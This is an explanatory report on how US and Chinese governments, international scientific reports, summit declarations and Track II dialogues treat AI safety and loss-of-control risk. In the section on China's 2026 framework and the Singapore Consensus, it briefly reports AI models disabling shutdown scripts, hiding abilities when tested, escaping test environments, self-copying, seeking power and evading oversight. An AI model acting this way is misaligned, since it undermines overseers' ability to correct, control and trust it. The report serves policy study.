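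TC260 also set pass marks for these risks. A company had to put at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be free of all 31 risks. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It had to answer at least 95% of a sample of permitted ones, including questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass by making its model refuse everything political. Companies submitted the results when they registered a service with the authorities. TC260 set no test or pass mark to go with the sentence about deception, self-replication and weapons.

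In early 2024, Chinese regulators put political content well ahead of catastrophic risk. Their requirements were for chatbots and similar services open to the public, and it was much easier at the time to test a chatbot for forbidden opinions than for an ability to copy itself. That would explain why they did not require a test for self-replication, but not why they left out a simple test of whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon.

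If American and Chinese negotiators agreed to exchange "safety results" without naming the tests, they could expect entirely different information. A Chinese model could score 100% on the 31 risks and still give a terrorist useful advice, and an American model could pass every bioweapons test and fail in China because of an answer about Taiwan. The American government has political requirements too. In July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", but that rule is for government purchases and isn't part of what American officials usually mean by AI safety.

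"Loss of control" can mislead in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, quotes a warning in the 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This warning is about people misusing dangerous knowledge, not about an AI acting against its operators' wishes. Counting every use of the phrase in Chinese documents as a warning about such an AI would therefore give too high a figure.

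The sharpest conflict is over chips. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists among its safety risks that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. American officials defend those controls as a way to keep dangerous AI from an adversary.

Chinese officials clearly fear that technology will escape the order of state and society, but the 2026 framework also contains a good deal about technology escaping human control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary on the framework, oversimplifies when it attributes only the first fear to China and the second to the United States.

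### What has replaced the documents since

Neither of the two government documents in the comparison of dangerous capabilities is still current. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended companies' duty to report test results. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not restore that duty, but it still calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so American policy continues to treat misuse as a danger. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), objects that companies are now "deciding for themselves" which models are dangerous. It would have government agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards at each higher level.

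The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on TC260's requirements, took effect in November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark, and adds DeepSeek to the list of drafters. But its requirements no longer include the passage about deception, self-replication and weapons, which was the only official Chinese text on AI escaping control that Wasil and Durgin quoted. CSET says in its introduction to the English translation that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

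Chinese officials still address the subject, but they moved it to the governance framework, which TC260 has updated every year since 2024. The third edition, from September 2026, describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to get a better score. The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can predict or control. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the framework also covers AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. These risks are much closer to the fears of Bengio and other AI safety researchers than one sentence about being cautious.

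The framework is not binding. The law professor Wen Yuheng described it on Chinese state television as guidance that regulators can measure companies against (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). As of September 2026, the tests for registering a chatbot still covered political content, while the fullest official account of AI escaping control was in this non-binding framework.

That difference may be shrinking. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in May 2026 three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. They told developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. If the final version includes tests for loss of control and the marks needed to pass them, as the chatbot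 rules do for political content, it will be good evidence that Chinese officials' concern about loss of control has become a priority.

Wasil and Durgin's conclusion that Chinese official texts acknowledge extreme risks is better supported now than when they published it, even though the passage they relied on is gone. The overlap that Siddiqui and colleagues found is less certain, because they had only 14 American documents and a major one has since been lost. Nobody appears to have repeated their study with 2026 texts. A new count would probably still find the two governments close on misuse, but on loss of control it might find Chinese official documents closer to the views of American researchers than to those of the American government.

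Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Concordia works to bring the two sides together, so Tse has some reason to stress the agreement, but the documents suggest that his description also fits the two governments. The documents also share a priority that neither study was designed to look for. TC260's 2026 framework calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and the Pentagon's strategy from the same year says "Speed wins". An official in either country who wanted to slow AI down for safety reasons would have to argue against their own government's written policy.

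## Scientific reports on AI safety and the summit declarations beside them

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February 2026, reviews the evidence on how advanced AI could do harm and how people might prevent it. Twenty-nine countries each nominated someone to advise on it. Twenty-seven of those countries also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which came out of an AI summit in India the same month and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

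This seems to support the common claim that governments have shifted their focus from safety towards adoption and competitiveness while scientists' priorities have not changed. The claim is largely right about governments' summit declarations but less accurate about the work of their testing institutes. The scientists' own documents have also changed more than the claim suggests.

### How the Bletchley summit led to a scientific report

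Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI risks. British ministers then told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report. An interim version came out in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

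The UK government drew its principles for the report partly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Under the procedures the UK government (2024) published, contributors try to reach a consensus, explain where and why experts disagree, and can have their dissent recorded.

Bengio and a team of more than 30 writers control the report's content. They send drafts to an Expert Advisory Panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel. Britain also supplies some of the staff, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

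At least 17 of the 31 advisory panel members on the UK government's list, updated in July 2025, worked for a government or an intergovernmental organisation. France had nominated its national AI coordinator and Canada its chief science adviser, while China had nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan an executive at Sony. The panel's acceptance of a finding therefore partly reflects agreement between outside experts and officials. But members give only technical feedback, so an official who doesn't object to the chapter on loss of control has not committed any government to acting on it.

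Bengio and colleagues present their job as summarizing evidence so that policymakers can decide, and neither the report nor its panel endorses any policy. Going further would probably have broken the arrangement, since a ministry employee can accept a finding about what AI models can do much more easily than a recommendation that countries license them. As a result, readers can learn little from the report about how far its writers think countries should bind themselves. The writers devote about 50 pages to risk management, nearly as many as to the risks themselves, but don't recommend that governments require any of the methods they describe.

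### What the 2026 edition covers, and which government left

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. This choice shows what they prioritized, but they also wanted to complement other assessments that cover the omitted subjects, including one by the United Nations, so it doesn't mean that they consider bias unimportant.

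The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into three categories. Malicious use covers scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. Malicious use takes up about half of the pages on risk, although the longest chapter, by about a page, is on loss of control. The emphasis on malicious use roughly matches the concerns of the specialists in the Delphi study, who ranked weapons and cyberattacks first. They ranked power centralization second, but the report has no chapter on it.

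In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". According to the report, models now more often detect when they are being tested, so governments that rely on testing before release may miss a dangerous ability.

The 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries, including China, India and Britain, as well as the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Of the 30 countries on the 2025 list, only the United States was missing. Its nominee in July 2025 had been Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why.

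American researchers stayed involved in the report, and its writers and senior advisers include people from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley. This is one of the few cases in which a country's outside experts endorsed a safety document but its government refused to. The refusal is weak evidence of what American officials think of the risks, because the administration had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement only weeks earlier and may have objected to another international commitment rather than to anything in the report.

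### What governments declared at four summits

The Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and supports "pro-innovation" regulation, so governments' interest in growth isn't new, but most of the text is about danger. The signatories, which included the United States and China, accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They named misuse and "issues of control" as risks, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories took on only light duties, mainly to study the risks together and develop their own policies.

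Governments went into more detail in Seoul in May 2024, and the Australian government republished the results in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two kinds of severe risk: models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

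China did not sign either Seoul text, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the separate safety commitments for companies.

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, does not mention those thresholds and no longer mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the priority that describes what AI should be like, and the other five priorities concern access, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. A short paragraph praises the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and notes the voluntary commitments that came out of them.

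Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement in Paris, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States refused. Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, later wrote in a letter that the government had agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

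The United States gave no reason for refusing, according to the Law Gazette. The best clue is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and added that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". But the statement contained very little about safety, and Washington may have objected more to its language on inclusion, sustainability or international governance. It would be wrong to count both refusals as votes against safety, because Britain complained that the text was too weak on security.

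A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing it, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The count grew after the summit from the 86 countries first reported in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), which also reported that critics found the text too generic to protect the public. "Secure and Trusted AI" is one of seven themes, which also include skills, science and energy efficiency. Under that theme, governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

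| Summit | Place of safety in the text | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Main subject, with "catastrophic" harm possible | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | One of three goals, with specific severe risks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Part of one priority in six, and a short paragraph | Refused | Signed | Refused |
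| New Delhi, February 2026 | Security is part of one theme in seven; "safety" is absent | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Only two of these texts, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, have both American and Chinese signatures. The Bletchley declaration described the danger openly but placed few demands on anyone, and the New Delhi declaration did not mention the danger at all. China did not sign the Seoul text, which is the most detailed on safety. Four summits are too few to establish a pattern, and China's absence in Seoul may have had nothing to do with the wording, but there is no record of the two governments jointly accepting anything as specific as a risk threshold at a summit.

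### Did governments move while scientists stayed?

The declarations plainly put less emphasis on safety over time, and the growing number of signatories doesn't fully explain the change. A text for 90 countries has to suit many countries that will never build a frontier model and care more about access to AI. But 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley also endorsed the New Delhi text, so nearly all the governments that warned of catastrophe in 2023 accepted a declaration in 2026 that left out that warning.

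The host strongly influences a summit's subject. Britain called its meeting a "Safety Summit", France chose "Action" and India "Impact". In a foreword to the scientific report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" as AI grows more capable, and pointed to model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None of this appears in the New Delhi Declaration, from the summit India hosted the same month. Governments may have decided to leave frontier risks to scientists and use the summits for subjects on which more countries want something. That division of labour would make sense if the summits acted on the scientists' findings, but the declaration does not mention the report.

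Institutions have also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Its associated consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. An official at the standards agency that runs the consortium said the aim was to encourage "more extraordinary AI technological innovations".

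The work has changed less than the names. The renamed American consortium has six task groups, including one for testing and evaluation, one for risks and impacts, and one for chemical and biological security. The government would have little use for these groups if it had lost interest in dangerous capabilities. FedScoop adds that the consortium has never made its meetings or accomplishments public, so outsiders cannot tell how much any of the groups will do.

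The claim that scientists "stayed" focused on safety is hard to test with a document like the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned it to study safety, so its writers were always going to write about that, whereas a summit has to cover everything governments want from AI. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates the distance between scientists and officials. AI researchers in general were never united behind caution, as the 2023 survey of AI authors showed.

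Scientists who work on AI safety have also begun to talk about adoption. The Singapore Consensus, a 2026 agreement on research priorities, argues that uncertainty about safety is holding back the use of AI, and that more reliable AI agents would help innovation as well as prevent harm. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) similarly argues that trust and adoption both depend on understanding why AI systems behave as they do. Scientists may believe this argument, or they may have noticed that officials now listen to it. Either way, the two groups' documents sound more alike than the contrast between Bengio's report and the New Delhi Declaration would suggest.

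### The institute network and the UN panel

Scientists and officials come closest to sharing a workplace in governments' own testing bodies. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU said they wanted an international network of AI safety institutes, and it began work in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement, which Canada's innovation department published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they promised to advance research on the risks of advanced AI and to work together on testing.

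In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the UK government announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and people from industry and civil society took part in the meeting.

Many of the network's staff are technical researchers employed by governments, so when they agree on how to test a model, they agree as both scientists and officials. The United States has stayed a member after declining to back Bengio's report, which suggests that it objects less to measuring what AI can do than to joint statements about risk. Measurement suits a government that wants to avoid committing to a policy, since a test result doesn't oblige anyone to act. The network's main weakness is that China is not a member.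 The network's tests can help allies rely on one another's results, but they don't give American and Chinese officials a common method.

China does belong to the United Nations, whose Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and broader. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists researchers at Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Scientists write the panel's reports, and governments respond to them.

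The panel presented its first report in the summer of 2026, arguing that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. At the presentation, the EU's representative stressed the need for independent science and warned of a race to the bottom, while the American representative, White House adviser Katie Strickland, talked about AI adoption and economic growth.

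Like Bengio's other report, this one makes no policy recommendations, which Mila attributes to a fear that the panel's work might become politicized. It also leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons, a large gap because researchers and US national security practitioners both support limits on such weapons.

### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), was published in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including scientists and officials. Among them were staff of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group.

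Officials took part as authors. An employee of Singapore's media and technology regulator sat on the steering committee. The contributors include people from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the Chinese government. The list names no US government body, so American researchers appear to have joined without their government, as with Bengio's report.

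The document groups research into four areas:

- Risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous abilities
- Development of trustworthy, secure and reliable systems
- Control of systems after release, including ways to monitor and interrupt them
- Societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse

Resilience became a separate area in 2026, because the contributors had concluded from the growing number of incidents that prevention alone was not enough.

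The contributors call three subjects critical after the events of the past year, though they do not rank the four areas. The first is the rise in misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. New models have increased the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The second is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The contributors estimate that these are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. The third is AI that resists oversight, for example by behaving differently when it detects a test. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people may struggle to check whether the supervision works.

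The contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. They are blunter about child safety, where they say the science is fairly mature but protection is held back because companies have not adopted common standards and people can easily strip safeguards out of models. Researchers have an obvious interest in calling for more research, so their admission that a lack of it may not be the main bottleneck deserves some weight. If they are right, solving the problem depends on the governments and companies that decide what developers must do.

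### How much agreement on research is worth

A consensus among more than 100 people from rival countries might contain only points that nobody objected to. The *Expert Survey: AI Safety & Security Research Priorities* offers a partial check, because it collected ratings instead of producing a joint text. Fifty-three specialists rated 105 areas of technical research for importance and for tractability (how likely work on them is to make progress). The most promising areas centred on early warning and monitoring. They included tests for specific abilities (helping to make weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception), understanding how new abilities emerge as models grow, and better oversight of AI agents.

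The Singapore document also covers most of those subjects. Its contributors probably didn't just settle on bland topics, since the specialists surveyed chose similar ones without having to satisfy a Chinese or American colleague. But the survey's 53 respondents can't know 105 fields equally well, and its combined score for importance and tractability favours problems that look solvable over problems that might matter more.

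The agreement between the other documents is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same people wrote them. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Kwan Yee Ng worked on both the report and the Consensus. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on the report and helped steer the Consensus. If these people are wrong about what matters most, all three projects could share the mistake.

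The Singapore contributors write that much safety research "serves every party at little to no competitive cost", at least where it does not involve valuable trade secrets. If so, research is easy to agree on because it requires almost no sacrifice, and agreement on it can't show what companies or governments would put first if they had to choose.

The contributors agree that once a developer releases an open-weight model, its risks spread across borders and nobody can take it back. They want research on testing these models before release, filtering dangerous knowledge out of their training data and tracing harmful copies. Their research priorities for open-weight models do not include withholding a model that does badly in testing. Meta and Alibaba, which have both released open-weight models, could support the research without changing their business. A proposal to restrict releases would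 probably have divided the companies, and perhaps the academics too, since most researchers in the 2024 UCL survey wanted advanced models to be open source.

The agreement on research reflects shared priorities, but only about what people most need to find out. Testing has the widest support. It appears throughout the Singapore document and the survey of specialists, the institute network exists largely for it, and US national security practitioners rated it the most effective protection against catastrophe. Officials and outside experts evidently both want to know what AI systems can do.

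They have not shown that they agree on what should happen when a test finds something dangerous. A few items on the Singapore list come close to addressing this, including "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control, secure access for independent testers and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. Each would require someone to accept a burden, such as a company letting outsiders examine its best model or a government acknowledging an attack. Whether the companies and agencies on the contributor list do these things will be much better evidence of their priorities than their signatures.

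## Unofficial talks between scientists, and how expert agreement affects what governments can agree

When scientists from rival countries agree on what to research, their governments still have to decide what to do with the results. Before a government promises anything, it needs advice it trusts on whether the promise would make it safer and whether it could catch the other side cheating. Scientists have tried to supply some of that advice through Track II talks, which are unofficial talks between private citizens of different countries. (Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I.)

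American and Soviet scientists held unofficial talks about nuclear weapons from 1957, and Chinese and Western scientists began a similar series about AI in 2023. Participants in both series agreed on a good deal, but their influence depended on what officials wanted at the time.

### How experts come to influence governments

The political scientist Peter Haas set out the best-known theory of this influence in the journal *International Organization* in 1992. Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a set of policies they want. Such a network gains influence when officials face an unfamiliar problem. The officials may not know what their country's interests are, so they ask people who seem to understand the problem,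 and the answers shape what the officials try to get. If members take government jobs, the network's influence can outlast the crisis that first made officials listen.

AI researchers as a whole do not fit this definition well. Surveys have found them divided over whether AI could escape human control and how fast it should advance, so they don't share beliefs about causes or policies. The smaller group of scientists who attend AI safety dialogues comes much closer.

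Emanuel Adler applied the theory to nuclear arms control in the same issue of the journal. In his account, American strategists and scientists at universities and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, worked out in the late 1950s how two enemies could make nuclear war less likely by limiting certain weapons. Some of them went on to advise or join the Kennedy administration, and their ideas later reached Soviet scientists and officials. If Adler is right, experts had to persuade one government before the two could agree, so a joint statement by scientists from both countries may be less useful than it looks if neither government listens to them.

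### What the Pugwash conferences achieved

The ideas reached Moscow partly through the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from East and West first met in 1957. The meetings grew out of a 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

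Scientists' part in the test ban is fairly easy to trace. Each side feared that the other would test bombs underground and pass off the tremors as earthquakes. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", that the host country could not secretly tamper with. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three of them, along with two or three inspections a year.

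The offer failed. Khrushchev had gathered from earlier contacts with Americans that so few inspections would satisfy Washington, but the US government was asking for eight to ten. Although the scientists' idea had reached a leader's letter, the governments settled in 1963 on a treaty that needed neither black boxes nor inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

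The argument over missile defence took longer. In 1964 American scientists told their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through. Many of the Soviet scientists found it odd to object to defence. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it. But in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

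Scholars disagree about how much the scientists contributed to the treaty. Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the meetings gave Soviet reformers technical arguments to use at home, and that these arguments worked when the reformers had access to the leadership. Sceptics point out that other causes were enough to produce the treaty. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, and the United States had started its own missile defence programme, which Moscow wanted to stop.

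The Soviet government also approved its participants' travel and expected reports when they came home. This made the scientists good messengers, but it makes it hard to tell whether a scientist had changed the government's mind or the government was using the scientist to test an idea. Some American politicians distrusted Pugwash, and in 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee portrayed it as an instrument of Soviet propaganda. The cautious conclusion is that Pugwash supplied ideas and methods that governments could use once they had their own reasons to want a deal.

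### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Gardels, who edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) as a similar exchange for AI. The institute hosted one of the meetings, so this favourable comparison is not neutral. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from AI companies, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

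| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself on its own, seeks power, deceives its creators, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body for AI safety authorities, proof of safety from developers, and global funds for research on safety and verification |
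| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory testing and monitoring, red lines that countries can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |

The Venice statement, which Gardels reprints, is the most detailed. Its signatories wanted countries to register advanced models and to set thresholds at which a model comes close to a red line. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the chance of harm is low, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. Countries that did not comply might lose access to markets. The research funds would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. Governments have not agreed to anything like this at any AI summit.

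Earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes, but in Shanghai the participants wrote that some existing systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' control.

The signatories over the years include the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance and a researcher at Anthropic. A few were officials, such as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's media and technology regulator. The Chinese participants have better government connections than the Americans. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, China's cabinet, while the organisers list no serving US federal official among the signatories. The participants came because they already worried about advanced AI, so their agreement is poor evidence of what Chinese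 or American scientists generally think.

### Did officials take up the scientists' ideas?

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. That reaction is weak evidence that the officials would act on the proposals. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who took part in the Shanghai dialogue, met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, one of the 24 members of the Communist Party's Politburo. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, thinks Hinton probably raised frontier risks such as loss of control, but acknowledges that the official summaries do not list the risks discussed.

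The founding of a new institution is better evidence of experts' influence than a meeting. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and research centres launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere. Yao, Fu and Xue are among its leading figures. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and called its creation a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophic risks. In July 2025, a director at China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the association had the government's support.

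But when Singer and colleagues studied the association, it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models or regulating companies at home. They think the government backed it chiefly because it wanted a place in international discussions. They also trace Chinese scientists' interest in the subject to the late 2010s, years before the first dialogue, and give some of the credit to the Bletchley summit, so the dialogues were one influence among several.

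Chinese leaders have since used language close to the scientists'. MIRI quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. The Venice signatories wanted similar emergency preparations. Xi's advisers could have taken these ideas from the dialogues, from other Chinese scientists or from news of AI incidents. Neither the Chinese nor the American government appears to have banned the kinds of system on the Beijing list.

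### Other unofficial talks, including the visits of 2026

Concordia AI has counted 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. One of the oldest, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, has covered AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue did begin before those talks, but the two governments also had their own reasons to meet. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman review seven years of the dialogue and discuss fears the two countries share, including cyberattacks and biological threats that AI makes easier.

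In April 2026 three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI, a trip they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Steven Kelly had served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall had directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre. Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, for spotting early signs that an AI system is slipping out of control. The three found that some of their most substantive conversations took place outside the formal sessions, with researchers, company representatives and officials. Former officials are well suited to such visits because they know what their old colleagues would need to hear.

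Some talks include both officials and people outside government. In August 2026, about 40 people, including Chinese officials, scholars from both countries and American business figures, attended a "Track 1.5" dialogue in Beijing, according to the Chinese state media report *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Global Times, 2026). The Communist Party's international department hosted it with the Asia Society, an American organisation, and AI was one of several topics.

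### What experts contribute to an agreement

Experts can help first by defining the problem. American and Chinese officials both want AI to be "controllable", but the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the word can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. Scientists can replace it with something observable, such as an AI system copying itself to another computer without permission, which is the same event in either country.

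Once governments know what they want to forbid, they need a way to check compliance. Scientists from both sides can develop the method together, so that neither side has to trust a device that only the other understands. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped both governments accept limits on the size of tests. The Venice signatories wanted similar work on AI, so that a country could confirm a developer's test results without obtaining the developer's secrets.

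Governments also need experts to draft technical annexes, run inspections and explain the results to ministers. The Kennedy administration could draw on people who had spent years thinking about arms control. Kimmel writes that the US and Chinese governments are both still at an early stage of recruiting people who can work with AI companies on policy.

Finally, experts can carry messages between governments. Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu of Tsinghua University suggested in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (2024) that Track II participants should meet before official talks to find where the two sides agree, and again afterwards to work out the details. They say official talks on AI easily turn into arguments about sanctions and technology restrictions, which scholars can more easily set aside. But informal contacts can also give a leader the wrong idea of what the other side will accept, as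 happened in the dispute over test-ban inspections.

Company experts know the most about the best models, but they are harder to rely on for all of this. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, point out that a developer may not want its employees at such talks in case they reveal what it has achieved in private. A company can also stay silent because the facts would invite regulation, and officials cannot easily tell the two motives apart. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year.

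Companies can also lobby, and an expert whose employer would lose money under a treaty may sincerely believe that the treaty is unworkable. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped found one of the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories, testified against the test ban in 1963. He was a leading expert on the subject, and the laboratory had an interest in continuing to test.

### What fails when only one group agrees

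In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the EU's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems. A month before, six American companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists had no power to create the body they had described in detail. They also did not speak for everyone in the field. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and blames the recent incidents on poor engineering.

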